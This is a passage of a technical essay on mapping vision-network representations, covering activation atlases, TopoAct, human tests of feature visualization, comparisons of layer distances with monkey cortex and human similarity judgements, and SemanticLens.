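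The change in the pictures between layers is better evidence than the change in the map's outline. Each layer had its own UMAP run, and a peninsula can grow just because UMAP exaggerates a gap. The atlases are also not aligned with one another, unlike Li and Scheidegger's maps of the same network.

### A baseball on a grey whale

An atlas can also cover a single class. The program keeps only the vectors that contribute to that class and arranges them with t-SNE, which gave better results here than UMAP. Google's summary of *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* shows a "red fox" atlas with pointed ears, white snouts in red fur, and snowy or wooded backgrounds.

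To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues positioned each vector horizontally by the difference between its attributions to the two classes, and used t-SNE only for the vertical position. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", one of the pictures on the shark side looked like a baseball. They guessed that the network uses the same activations for a ball's red stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. They pasted a small picture of a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

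Comparing "snorkel" with "scuba diver" gave a similar result. Something round and metallic on the diver's side strongly supported "steam locomotive", so the network may use its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. A patch of noodles was less effective at changing "frying pan" to "wok", as expected from their position closer to the middle of the atlas's horizontal axis.

Carter and colleagues then tested ten patches on 1,000 training images each. The network's classification changed to the predicted class for about 2 in 5 images. The rate rose to about 1 in 2 when they chose the best of the four corners and the most effective patch size for each image. They also tried patches of random noise, to check that the patches didn't work merely by covering part of the original object.

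This is good evidence that a person can learn something true about the network from an atlas, because the prediction could have failed. But it does not test the map, because the horizontal axis came from attributions, which the program computes from the layer without t-SNE or any other projection. The ten patches were also a selection, and Carter and colleagues say that not every comparison of classes reveals such a patch. A control using a picture of an orange would have made the explanation stronger. If the orange changed the network's classification from whale to shark as often as the baseball does, the red stitching would not be the reason.

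### Averages, cell size and settings

Each picture in an atlas is drawn from the average of the vectors in a cell, and that average may resemble none of them. Suppose UMAP put two equally large groups of vectors into one cell, with every vector of length 10 and the two groups at right angles to each other. Their average would have length 7.1 and lie at 45 degrees to both groups. A feature visualization of that average might mix fur with water, even though no patch in the dataset produced that combination. A mapmaker could reveal such cells by printing on the map the average cosine between each cell's vectors and their mean.

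Larger cells make this more likely. Carter and colleagues compare choosing the cell size to choosing the bins of a histogram, and note that a poor choice can hide important features in the averages. In some of their later atlases, zooming in divides the map into smaller cells. The atlas also depends on the settings of UMAP or t-SNE, and the two methods can give different atlases of the same layer. An atlas takes from several minutes to several hours to compute. A million vectors were more than necessary, since 100,000 were often enough.

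A layer's neurons can also activate in combinations that no sampled image triggered, and the atlas does not show how one concept might combine with another. Carter and colleagues concede that atlases of two slightly different networks are hard to compare.

They did try to avoid the averaging problem by grouping the vectors in the layer's full space. K-means divides vectors into a chosen number of groups, each around its own mean. This guarantees that every average lies close to vectors the network really produces, which a cell on a UMAP map does not. They also tried a variant that uses angles, and DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions. They judged the resulting pictures worse and harder to interpret, and they also preferred the grid because the map can be zoomed without rearranging it. The first reason is weak, since it matters more that a group is real than that its picture is clear. Nobody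 measured which groups were more faithful to the layer.

### TopoAct: a graph of groups in the full space

In *TopoAct*, Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) grouped the vectors in the layer's full space instead of on a flat map. They also used InceptionV1, and took one vector from a random position in each of 300 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, for a total of 300,000 vectors per layer.

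Their method, called mapper, produces a graph, a set of dots joined by lines. It computes the length of every activation vector and divides the range of lengths into 70 overlapping intervals. Within each interval, DBSCAN groups the vectors that are close together by L2 distance. Each group becomes a dot, and a line joins two dots if their groups share at least one vector. Groups from different intervals can share vectors because the intervals overlap. For example, if one interval covers lengths 10 to 20 and the next covers 17 to 27, a vector of length 18 belongs to both. The graph forks where one group shares vectors with two groups in the next interval.

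In mixed4c, Rathore and colleagues found a fork at a group of 381 vectors. The group's top three classes were "rugby ball", "Indian elephant" and "wig", which seem to have nothing in common. Feature visualizations of the average vectors showed animal legs, mainly those of dogs and horses, along one branch and distorted human faces along the other. A possible explanation is that photographs of rugby players contain both legs and faces. On t-SNE and UMAP maps of the layer, Rathore and colleagues found the same vectors scattered all over, with no fork.

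To check whether the fork was real, they made a PCA map of only its vectors, and the two branches ran in different directions. A PCA map of all 300,000 vectors did not show this, but the fork's vectors again stood apart on a map of about 86,000 vectors from the surrounding region. PCA never increases the distance between vectors, so the separation on that map must exist in the layer. The check is weaker evidence for the fork's shape, because mapper had already selected vectors that form separate groups.

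Graphs can also contain loops. In mixed4d, six groups formed a ring that seemed to pass through the fur, noses, ears and eyes of dogs and foxes. The picture for one of the six was a muddled average over foxes, Siamese cats and hogs. In a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10, horses and deer formed a clear fork in the last layer but in none of the earlier ones. The layer where such a fork first appears could show where a network begins to distinguish two classes.

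The graph avoids the distortions of a flat map but introduces others. Because the intervals sort vectors by length, lines connect only groups that differ somewhat in activation strength. Two vectors that point the same way with lengths 10 and 40 have a cosine distance of zero, yet they end up in distant parts of the graph. The length of a drawn line also doesn't measure distance in the layer. DBSCAN needs a setting for how close two vectors must be to count as neighbours, and Rathore and colleagues either fixed it at 1,000 or adapted it to each layer, with values from 260 to 1,750. They picked their forks and loops by eye and don't count how many others lacked a clear meaning.

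### Photographs against synthetic pictures

TopoAct shows photographs from each group beside the synthetic pictures, and Rathore and colleagues used both to interpret their forks and loops. The atlas fills its cells with synthetic pictures alone, on the assumption that viewers learn more from them than from photographs. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on people. Each question concerned one feature map (the grid of outputs from a single filter) in InceptionV1. The participant saw nine pictures that activate it strongly and nine that activate it least, and then chose which of two new photographs also activates it strongly. The example pictures were either photographs from ImageNet or feature visualizations. Someone guessing would be right 50% of the time.

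Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second, which also used single example pictures. Borowski and colleagues had meant the photographs only as a baseline, but participants did better with them and were faster and more confident. Experts did no better than lay people. Feature maps that earlier researchers had picked for being easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen ones.

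A supporter of feature visualization could object that the test favored photographs as examples because participants also had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how a network responds to natural images. The test was also as easy as possible, since the two photographs participants judged came from opposite extremes of activation.

Synthetic pictures might still be better at showing what causes a unit to respond. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear in dogs' faces, so photographs can't easily show whether a unit responds to the eye or to the whole face. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether synthetic pictures show causes better, using 323 online workers. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two versions, each with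 a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels covering a different part. Participants chose which version activates the unit more. Someone who knows what the unit responds to should be able to tell which square covers it.

| Experiment | Photographs | Synthetic pictures | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | 92% | 82% | close to 50% |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment, same display | 91% | 72% | not tested |
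| Borowski and colleagues, one example picture | 73% | 65% | not tested |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered photographs | 66–67% | 67% | 60% |

In the test with covered photographs, synthetic pictures and example photographs helped people about equally, and neither helped much. People got 60% right with no examples, perhaps by assuming that the main object matters. Showing five photographs with four synthetic pictures gave about the same accuracy as either kind alone.

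The row for one example picture is closest to an atlas, which has a single synthetic picture in each cell. The comparison isn't exact, because an atlas shows average vectors instead of single feature maps, and the neighbouring cells provide context. But these results don't support replacing the photographs outright. An atlas would probably be easier to interpret if it showed a few real patches when the viewer selected a cell.

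The accuracy figures are probably too high. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the two-choice task but replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the ranking, number 25,000 of 50,000, which give almost no information about the feature. Participants still chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. They could still see the weakly activating examples, so they could rule out the photograph that resembled those and choose the other.

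This also affects comparisons between networks. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) used the same kind of task and concluded that neither larger networks nor larger datasets made single units easier to interpret. It reports the same for architecture and training method. ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, but Colin and colleagues found that the order reverses once each network's own baseline is subtracted. The objection applies less to the advantage of photographs, because Borowski and colleagues also found that advantage when they showed only strongly activating examples, so participants could not answer by elimination.

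### Synthetic pictures take a different route through the network

People may have difficulty with synthetic pictures only because the pictures look strange. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) raises a more serious doubt about whether the network processes these pictures the way it processes photographs.

They first showed that someone with access to a network can fake its feature visualizations. They added a small classifier to InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from synthetic pictures. Each altered unit gives its normal output for a photograph but responds to something unrelated when the input is synthetic, so its visualization can show the Mona Lisa, or a donut for a unit that detects feathers. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second method, they made all 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 produce nearly the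 same picture, with no loss of accuracy.

Such sabotage is probably rare, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They made a feature visualization for each class, ran it through the network and correlated its activations in every layer with those of photographs. If $r_{\text{same}}$ is the average correlation between photographs of one class, $r_{\text{diff}}$ that between photographs of different classes, and $r_{\text{vis}}$ that between visualizations and photographs of the same class, the normalized score is

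$$s=\frac{r_{\text{vis}}-r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}}-r_{\text{diff}}}$$

If the correlation is 0.5 for the same class, 0.2 for different classes and 0.26 for the visualization, the score is 0.2. A score of 1 means that the visualization activates a layer as another photograph of its class would, and 0 means that it activates the layer as a photograph of a different class would. The score was roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. A synthetic cat thus reaches the "cat" output through activations that bear little resemblance to those of real cats.

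Geirhos and colleagues visualized units of the last layer, whereas an atlas picture is optimized toward a vector in the layer being mapped. If the optimization works, the picture should therefore produce the right activations in that layer, but the activations in earlier layers could be just as unnatural. The same test could settle this by comparing each cell's picture with the photographs whose patches fell into the cell.

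They also proved a limit on what the most and least activating images can tell anyone. Suppose a unit's output $f(x)$ lies between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$. Someone who always guesses the midpoint is never wrong by more than half the range:

$$\left|f(x)-\frac{f_{\max}+f_{\min}}{2}\right|\le\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

For neural networks in general, no way of using the two extreme images can guarantee a smaller error, because two units can share the same extremes and give opposite outputs for another photograph. This limit concerns the worst case, and Borowski's participants predicted real units far better than chance. The reasoning also counts against showing only the most activating photographs, though with a dataset anyone can also look up photographs that activate the unit moderately.

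Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore a network but not to confirm an explanation, and always pairing it with dataset examples. Carter and colleagues' work with the baseball largely fits this advice, since they got the idea from the picture and tested it on real photographs.

### Newer pictures and newer tests

Later methods try to make synthetic pictures more natural. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) presents MACO, which keeps the strength of coarse and fine patterns at levels typical of photographs and optimizes only how the patterns line up. Its human study recruited 191 people and compared two versions of MACO with the older method and with no pictures. None of the four groups saw photographs as examples, so the study can't show whether MACO's pictures are as helpful as photographs.

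*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts the picture until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real reference photographs, rather than searching for the strongest activation. For each channel, it sorts the values from the picture and from the photographs and penalizes the squared differences between the two sorted lists. If a channel has the values 0, 0, 1 and 5 at four positions of a real photograph, a picture that repeats one pattern everywhere and gives 5, 5, 5 and 5 has a mean squared difference of 16.5. Older methods had no such penalty, which is one reason their pictures repeat the same eye or petal all over.

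ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of the class pictures VITAL made for it to the intended class, but only 29.4% of MACO's. CLIP, which had no part in making the pictures, recognised 66.6% of VITAL's and 12.9% of MACO's, compared with 69.1% of real photographs. Görgün and colleagues also placed synthetic pictures of five dog breeds on a t-SNE map with real photographs. VITAL's pictures fell in the middle of the right clusters, while those of an older method all landed on a single point away from the photographs. This agrees with what Geirhos and colleagues measured directly. However, distances in the layer itself would be better evidence than positions on the map, and VITAL's pictures land near the photographs partly because the method matches the activations of photographs.

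In a study with 58 people, VITAL's pictures got higher ratings than those of the other methods, and people's descriptions of them were closer to the correct class. But the study compared synthetic pictures only with each other. VITAL also needs photographs of the right kind to start, so it loses some of the independence from the dataset that made synthetic pictures attractive.

Colin and colleagues combined the two kinds of picture instead of comparing them. For each feature, they showed people a MACO picture, nine strongly activating photographs, and heatmaps of where in each photograph the feature was active. The features came from the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers. In one task, people clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active, and in another they described the feature in words. Neither task is multiple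 choice, so people can't answer by ruling out a wrong option. A click on a spot of average activation scores 50. If 70% of the photograph is below average and the click lands on a spot more active than 85% of it, the score is 75.

The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The median score for clicks was 86 for a transformer trained on labels, about 80 for CLIP, and 71 for DINOv2, which learned from images without labels or captions. Features that were active in a small area were easier to locate. Everyone saw both kinds of picture, so the results don't show which kind helped. When people described features in words, their confidence was a poor guide to how well they agreed. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, but their descriptions of the same feature agreed least for that network.

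## Layer distances compared with human judgement and the visual cortex

The participants in those studies tried to predict what a network responds to, but the researchers did not ask them whether images close together in a layer looked alike. To test whether a layer's distances match similarity measured outside the network, one group compared them with the activity of nerve cells in monkeys, and another with people's judgements of similarity.

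### An object map from AlexNet's sixth layer

Monkeys and people recognise objects with the inferotemporal cortex, or IT, a region towards the lower side of the brain. Earlier studies had found areas of IT that respond to faces, bodies or scenes, but large parts had no known speciality. In *A map of object space in primate inferotemporal cortex* (2020), Bao, She and colleagues looked for a single description of the whole region, and took it from AlexNet.

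They used 1,224 images, showing 51 objects from six categories at 24 angles each. They ran these through the network, recorded the sixth layer (fc6) and applied PCA. Fifty axes held 85% of the variance, and they used the first two as a flat map. To interpret an axis, they looked at the images at its two ends. The first axis ran from stubby, compact objects to spiky ones with long or thin parts, and the second from animate to inanimate things. Faces therefore fell in the stubby animate quarter of the map and bodies in the spiky animate quarter. Inanimate objects filled the other two quarters.

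These axis names depend on the images used. When Bao and colleagues used another set of 1,593 images, the second axis separated curved shapes from rectilinear ones and no longer clearly separated animate from inanimate things. Animals have few straight edges, so both names fit many of the same pictures.

Bao and colleagues also used the monkeys' data to choose the layer. They picked fc6 because it worked best for decoding, from the activity of a monkey's cells, which of 40 images the monkey had seen, so some agreement between the layer and the cortex was built in. But this choice did not guarantee that cells with similar preferences would lie together in the brain.

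### A predicted region in monkey cortex

The known face and body areas matched two quarters of the map. A third quarter matched a part of IT with no known speciality, which the researchers called "no man's land". They stimulated one spot there with a weak electric current while scanning the monkey's brain, and found a network of three connected patches whose cells preferred spiky inanimate objects.

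The remaining quarter of the object space held stubby inanimate objects, such as radios and cups. Caltech Magazine's *Object Lesson* says that Bao then showed monkeys objects from this quarter and found a network of regions that responded only to stubby objects. "Only" is too strong, because the responses of single cells rose steadily along a direction in the object space.

Bao and colleagues recorded 482 cells, including 215 in the no man's land network, 190 in the body network and 67 in the stubby network. They described each cell by its preferred axis, the direction in the 50-dimensional space along which its response rises. In 29 test cells, this model explained 49.1% of the variance in the responses on average. Responses in half of a cell's trials predicted 87.8% of the variance in the other half, so the model captured about 56% of the repeatable variance. Adding curved terms to the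 model made almost no difference.

They then sorted the cells by the similarity of their preferred axes, without using their positions in the brain. Four groups fit best, and they closely matched the four anatomical networks. The match disappeared when they removed the first two axes and repeated the analysis with the remaining ones. The cells' positions in the cortex thus followed the two axes on the flat map but none of the other 48.

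Shape and meaning are hard to separate in such a result, so Bao and colleagues repeated the brain scans with silhouettes and with invented objects. Some of the invented objects fell in the face quarter of the map but didn't look like faces. The four networks appeared again in the same arrangement. For the body network, the researchers also compared pictures of bodies with other pictures at the same position along the network's preferred axis. A picture's position on that axis described the responses better than whether it showed a body.

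The stubby network is the strongest evidence here, because the researchers predicted it from the layer before they found it. *High-dimensional topographic organization of visual features in the primate temporal lobe* reports a similar experiment that located all four networks in two monkeys. The paper also found that the four networks leave parts of the cortex unexplained, and it describes preferences in 25 dimensions instead of two.

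### Directions and distances on a PCA map

Bao and colleagues could connect the map to nerve cells because PCA is linear. If $z_k$ is an image's coordinate on axis $k$ and $p_k$ is the weight of that axis in a cell's preferred direction, the model of the cell's response is

$$r=c+\sum_{k=1}^{50}p_k z_k$$

where $c$ is a constant. Suppose a cell has $p_1=0.6$ and $p_2=0.8$. An image 5 units further along the first axis then produces a response 3 units higher, wherever on the map it starts, and 5 units along the second axis add 4. One can draw the cell's preference on the map as an arrow. On a t-SNE or UMAP map, such an arrow would point towards different changes in the layer at different places.

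The axes also give a formula for placing new images on the same map. Bao and colleagues projected pictures from earlier brain studies onto it and found a gradient from large objects to small ones. Pictures of English and Chinese words landed in one small area. A neighbour embedding has no such formula, so adding a new image requires another run or an approximate method.

A PCA map can understate the layer distance between two images but never overstate it. Within the 50 dimensions, the squared L2 distance is

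$$d^2=(z_1-z_1')^2+(z_2-z_2')^2+\sum_{k=3}^{50}(z_k-z_k')^2$$

and the map shows only the first two terms. If two images differ by 3 and 4 on the first two axes, they are 5 apart on the map. If they also differ by a total distance of 12 along the other 48 axes, they are 13 apart in the 50-dimensional space.

It takes fifty PCA axes to capture 85% of the variance in fc6, so two axes capture less, probably far less. Two cells with the same arrow may therefore prefer different objects, because their preferences can differ along the axes not shown.

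### Category or shape in the human brain

Faces are round and bodies have limbs, so a brain area that responds to faces may respond to the category, the shape or both. Yargholi and Op de Beeck (2023), in *Category Trumps Shape as an Organizational Principle of Object Space*, tested this in people. They used images that separated category, animacy and aspect ratio (how elongated an object is), and measured brain activity with fMRI, which tracks changes in blood flow. They found no tuning to aspect ratio, which an organization by stubby and spiky shapes should have produced, so they concluded that category matters more than shape.

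An earlier human study supports the same conclusion. In *Roles of Category, Shape, and Spatial Frequency*, He, Hung and Cheung (2020) showed people round and elongated animals and tools with similar overall image statistics. Brain regions selective for animals or tools still responded much more strongly to their own category. *Spiky and Stubby Objects in Human Visual Perception* cites another human fMRI study, by Coggan and Tong, that also did not find the monkey result.

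Kidder, Quek and Grootswagers (2024), in *Temporal dynamics provide new insights into the dimensions underlying object space*, suggest two possible reasons for the difference: the images were not the same as Bao's, and fMRI may be too slow to detect a brief signal. *Mapping object space dimensions* reports an experiment with EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp with much finer timing than fMRI. Twenty people saw Yargholi and Op de Beeck's images and silhouettes of them at five per second. The recordings contained information about aspect ratio, category and animacy, and which dominated depended on whether people saw the full images or the silhouettes.

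This EEG evidence is good evidence against the claim that the human brain ignores aspect ratio. It is weaker evidence against the claim about organization, because EEG shows when information is present much better than it shows where. The fMRI result is also limited. *Neuronal tuning and population representations of shape and category* points out that fMRI supports strong conclusions about the preferences of single neurons only with added assumptions.

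Monkeys and people may differ. *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership, Accounts for the Structure* describes recordings from 94 IT neurons in two monkeys, in which similarity of shape explained the responses better than shared category did. This fits Bao's result, but there is still little evidence for the same map in people. Bracci and Op de Beeck (2023) wrote that large gaps remain between networks and the human visual cortex despite some early similarities. In *Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex* (May 2026), van Dyck and Dobs still considered it unclear which properties of objects best explain the brain's preferences for certain categories.

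The dispute is about the brain, not the accuracy of the projection. Bao's map shows the two directions along which fc6's responses to those images vary most, whether or not human cortex uses them.

A layer's distances could closely match the cortex and still differ from people's judgements of which images are alike. Peterson et al. (2018) cite earlier work in which activity in human IT resembled activity in monkey IT more than it resembled people's similarity judgements. Comparisons with the cortex and with human judgement therefore need separate experiments.

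### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three images and picks the one that differs most from the other two. This implies that they consider the remaining pair the most similar. People don't have to rate similarity with a number, so it doesn't matter that one person's 6 out of 10 may be another's 8.

A network's activation vectors give a choice for the same three images. *Human alignment of neural network representations (2022)* compared many networks with people in this way. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, calculated the similarity of each pair as a dot product:

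$$S_{ij}=x_i\cdot x_j$$

The pair with the largest value counts as the most similar, and the third image is the network's odd one out. The network's accuracy is the share of triplets in which it picks the same image as people, and guessing would give an accuracy of 33.3%.

The dot product is related to L2 distance by

$$\|x_i-x_j\|^2=\|x_i\|^2+\|x_j\|^2-2\,x_i\cdot x_j$$

If all vectors have the same length, the pair with the largest dot product also has the smallest L2 and cosine distances. Otherwise the measures can disagree. Suppose images A, B and C produce the vectors (1, 0), (1.2, 0.2) and (4, 3). A and B are the closest pair by both L2 and cosine distance, so C is the odd one out. But the dot products are 1.2 for A and B, 4 for A and C, and 5.4 for B and C, so A is the odd one out by dot product. Anyone relating a map to odd-one-out scores should check that both use the same measure.

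Muttenthaler and colleagues used two collections of human answers. THINGS contains 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects. The researchers collected the second, Levels, from 473 people to distinguish three kinds of image triplet. Some showed three different categories, some showed three images of one category, and the rest showed two images of one category and one of another. Five people saw each triplet.

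People often disagree on these questions, so a network can't be expected to match every answer. For Levels, Muttenthaler and colleagues measured human agreement by comparing each person's answer with the majority answer of the others who saw the same triplet.

### Agreement on categories, disagreement between them

| Images in the triplet | Agreement between people | Networks before retraining | Networks after retraining |
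|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 61.9% | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% |
| Three from one category | 65.9% | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 89.2% | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% |

Before retraining, the networks did best when two of the images shared a category. Networks trained on ImageNet labels came close to human agreement or exceeded it, as expected, since the task closely resembles their training. A network trained to write captions did worst, at 70.4%.

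The networks matched human judgements least often on triplets of images from three different categories. ViT-B, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, matched them on only 36.1% of these triplets, hardly better than guessing. DINOv2, which was trained without labels, reached 57.4%. Two versions of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model that also handles text, did about as well as the best of the vision networks or slightly better.

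Muttenthaler and colleagues describe networks as good at local relations, such as those between dog breeds, and poor at global ones, such as those between dogs and fish. The middle row of the table only partly supports the claim about local relations. When all three images came from one category, most networks scored below 58%, and only DINOv1 (62.9%) came near human agreement. The networks agreed with people mainly about which images belong to the same category.

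This result and the *DeCAF* maps, on which broad groups of ImageNet categories formed clear regions, came from different networks, but a single layer could produce both. Regions on a t-SNE map depend on near neighbours, whereas a triplet with a dog, a lighthouse and a chair compares three images that are probably all far apart in the layer. A layer that orders these large distances almost at random could still produce a map with clear regions.

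### Retraining networks on human distances

Muttenthaler and colleagues tried to make the networks' distances between images more like human judgements. Collecting millions of human answers about ImageNet photographs would have cost too much, so they built a teacher network to imitate people and used its answers to retrain other networks.

The teacher was SigLIP, which learned from images and captions as CLIP did. They left its weights alone and transformed the vectors it produces:

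$$x'=Wx+b$$

Here $W$ is a table of weights and $b$ is a list of constants, both learned from the human answers in THINGS. Multiplying by $W$ can stretch the space along directions that matter to people and shrink it along those that don't.

Suppose one unit measures green texture and another measures how animal-like an image is. A lizard produces (3, 1), a leaf (3, 0) and a dog (0, 1). The lizard is a distance of 1 from the leaf and 3 from the dog, so the dog is the odd one out. If $W$ halves the first number and triples the second, the lizard moves to (1.5, 3), the leaf to (1.5, 0) and the dog to (0, 3). Now the lizard is 3 from the leaf and 1.5 from the dog, so the leaf is the odd one out. The network already represented that the lizard is an animal but gave this too little weight.

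Real networks also seem to contain such information. *Human alignment of neural network representations* found that a linear transformation of this kind substantially improved agreement with people, including on images and similarity tests not used in training. For SigLIP, accuracy on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a human ceiling of 66.7%.

A transformation fitted to one set of answers could also ruin useful neighbourhoods of images. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore added a penalty that keeps $W$ close to a uniform change of scale, which leaves each image's neighbours the same. They also trained the teacher on estimated probabilities of people's answers instead of single choices, so it learned where people are unsure.

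Next they ran the ImageNet training photographs through the teacher and used k-means to sort them into 500 groups. They formed ten million triplets by taking two photographs from one group and one from another. For each triplet, the teacher's three similarities become probabilities:

$$P_{ij}=\frac{\exp(S_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{\text{pairs}}\exp(S/\tau)}$$

The setting $\tau$ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the most similar pair. With $\tau=1$, similarities of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program then changed the weights of the network being retrained, called the student, until its own probabilities came close to the teacher's. It used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of mismatch that t-SNE uses:

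$$L=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{s=1}^{B}\;\sum_{\text{pairs}}P^{\text{teacher}}\log\frac{P^{\text{teacher}}}{P^{\text{student}}}+\lambda\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$$

Here $B$ is the number of triplets in a batch, $\theta$ are the student's weights and $\theta_0$ are their values before retraining. The last term penalizes large changes to the weights, so that the student keeps much of what it had learned.

After retraining, all the networks scored above 65% on triplets from three different categories. This is higher than the 61.9% agreement between people, but it doesn't show that the networks judge similarity better. The networks had to match the majority answer, which averages out individual quirks, whereas the human figure measures how often one person matches the others. On triplets from one category, the networks improved less and remained below human agreement.

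The retrained networks' uncertainty also matched people's more closely. Muttenthaler and colleagues treated slower answers as a sign that people were less sure. For the three-category triplets, the correlation between people's response time and the network's uncertainty rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

Other tests used different kinds of human judgement. In one, people had earlier arranged pictures on a screen so that similar objects lay close together. The researchers used rank correlation to compare the distances between pictures in these arrangements with the networks' similarities. The largest gain in correlation was more than fourteenfold. Because a correlation can't exceed 1, that network must have started below 0.07.

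Retraining also helped a simple classifier learn from only one labelled image per category, improving its accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. This suggests that the new distances are useful for more than matching human judgements.

### The two-dimensional picture before and after

Muttenthaler and colleagues also measured how the distances between ImageNet photographs changed. All distances tend to grow during training, so the researchers compared each change with the distances in the network as a whole. Photographs from the same everyday category, such as dogs, tended to move closer together. Those from different categories within a broad group, such as animals, moved somewhat closer, and those from different broad groups moved apart.

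The main example is lizards. In the original ViT-B, photographs of lizards were close to some photographs of plants and fruit because they had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After retraining, the lizards were closer to other animals and farther from unrelated things.

In two-dimensional projections of the representations, the categories overlap with little visible order for the original ViT-B but form separate groups for the retrained network. The original representations did have structure, although the caption calls them unstructured. The odd-one-out scores show that networks trained on labels were good at telling whether two images shared a category, which would be impossible if their vectors had no structure. The original ViT-B lacked a human-like arrangement of the categories.

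The pictures are also weak evidence of how far the groups moved apart, because the caption doesn't give the projection method and a neighbour embedding could exaggerate the gaps. The measured distances and the agreement with human judgement are much better evidence, since neither depends on the projection.

### When an accurate map looks wrong to a person

The original ViT-B layer places some lizards and fruit close together, so a map that shows lizards beside fruit could be accurate rather than the result of a projection error. If so, changing the projection's settings until the lizards appear with the other animals would make the map less accurate.

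The reverse mistake, accepting a map as accurate because it matches human expectations, is harder to notice. A map that puts every animal in one region looks sensible, so the viewer has little reason to check whether the region comes from the layer or from the projection.

Human judgement also varies as a standard. The instructions for Levels said participants could choose by meaning or by appearance, so one person might pair a lizard with a snake and another with a green leaf. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that judgements may vary between individuals and cultures, and that their models don't account for context. They also note that human judgements contain errors and contradictions, so matching them perfectly may be undesirable.

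People and networks may also represent shape differently. *Human shape representations are not an emergent property (2023)* concluded that learning to classify objects is not enough to produce human shape representations. People were selectively sensitive to changes in the relations between an object's parts, which the paper attributes to their tendency to infer a solid object from the image on the retina. A map of a network trained this way could place objects together that a person would separate because their parts are arranged differently.

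These disagreements are often the most useful part of the map for someone studying a network. For example, ViT-B places lizards beside fruit, so if a lizard is its only example of the category "animal", it may treat fruit as a better match than a dog. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that moving the lizards closer to other animals helped with this kind of generalization.

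## SemanticLens: neurons placed by the images that activate them most

A map of images can show that a layer puts lizards beside fruit, but not which neurons respond to the texture they share. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to map the neurons themselves. The method represents each neuron by the dataset examples that activate it most. A second network, usually CLIP, turns these examples into vectors, and neurons with similar vectors lie close together on the map. The paper appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in August 2025, and Fraunhofer HHI, the German institute where the method's developers work, offers an online demo.

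### From photographs to one vector per neuron

The main example is ResNet50v2, a version of the image classifier ResNet-50 trained for longer. The program runs 50,000 ImageNet photographs through it and, for each neuron, keeps the 30 that activate it most. A "neuron" in a convolutional layer is a filter, and the program averages the filter's outputs over the grid to get one activation per photograph.

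A photograph usually contains more than the thing a neuron responds to, so the program crops it using concept relevance propagation (CRP). CRP traces the neuron's activation back through the earlier layers and scores each pixel's contribution. The crop includes every pixel that scores at least 1% of the maximum. For a neuron that responds to dogs' noses, the crop should contain a nose and leave out the sofa behind the dog.

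CLIP turns each crop $x$ into a vector $F(x)$. The vector for neuron $k$ is the average over its set of crops $E_k$:

$$\vartheta_k=\frac{1}{|E_k|}\sum_{x\in E_k}F(x)$$

Averaging over the crops weakens features that vary between them, such as the background. SemanticLens compares neurons by the cosine similarity of their vectors and uses UMAP to plot the vectors in two dimensions.

### The map of an ImageNet network

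Dreyer and colleagues mapped ResNet50v2's last layer before the category scores, using 50 photographs per neuron. They sorted the neurons into 60 groups with k-means and labelled each group with the terms from a prepared list that best matched its average vector. Neurons for animals lay on the left of the map and those for vehicles in the centre. Of the layer's 2,048 neurons, 146 matched "dog", compared with 34 for "insect", 32 for "food" and 31 for "bird". The high count for "dog" probably reflects the training task, since ImageNet's categories include more than a hundred dog breeds.

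On a similar map of the original ResNet-50, one group of neurons lay apart from the rest, and its photographs contained Chinese text. Such text is a known spurious correlation in ImageNet, meaning that it often appears in photographs of a category without being part of that category. UMAP exaggerates gaps, so the group's separation is weak evidence, but the photographs show that the network has neurons for the text.

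### Searching for neurons with words

CLIP places texts in the same space as images, so a user can type "watermark" and get the neurons whose vectors lie closest to the vector of that word. The search uses the full vectors and doesn't depend on the UMAP layout. If $t$ is the vector of the query and $t_0$ that of an empty prompt, the score of neuron $k$ is

$$a_k=\cos(\vartheta_k,t)-\cos(\vartheta_k,t_0)$$

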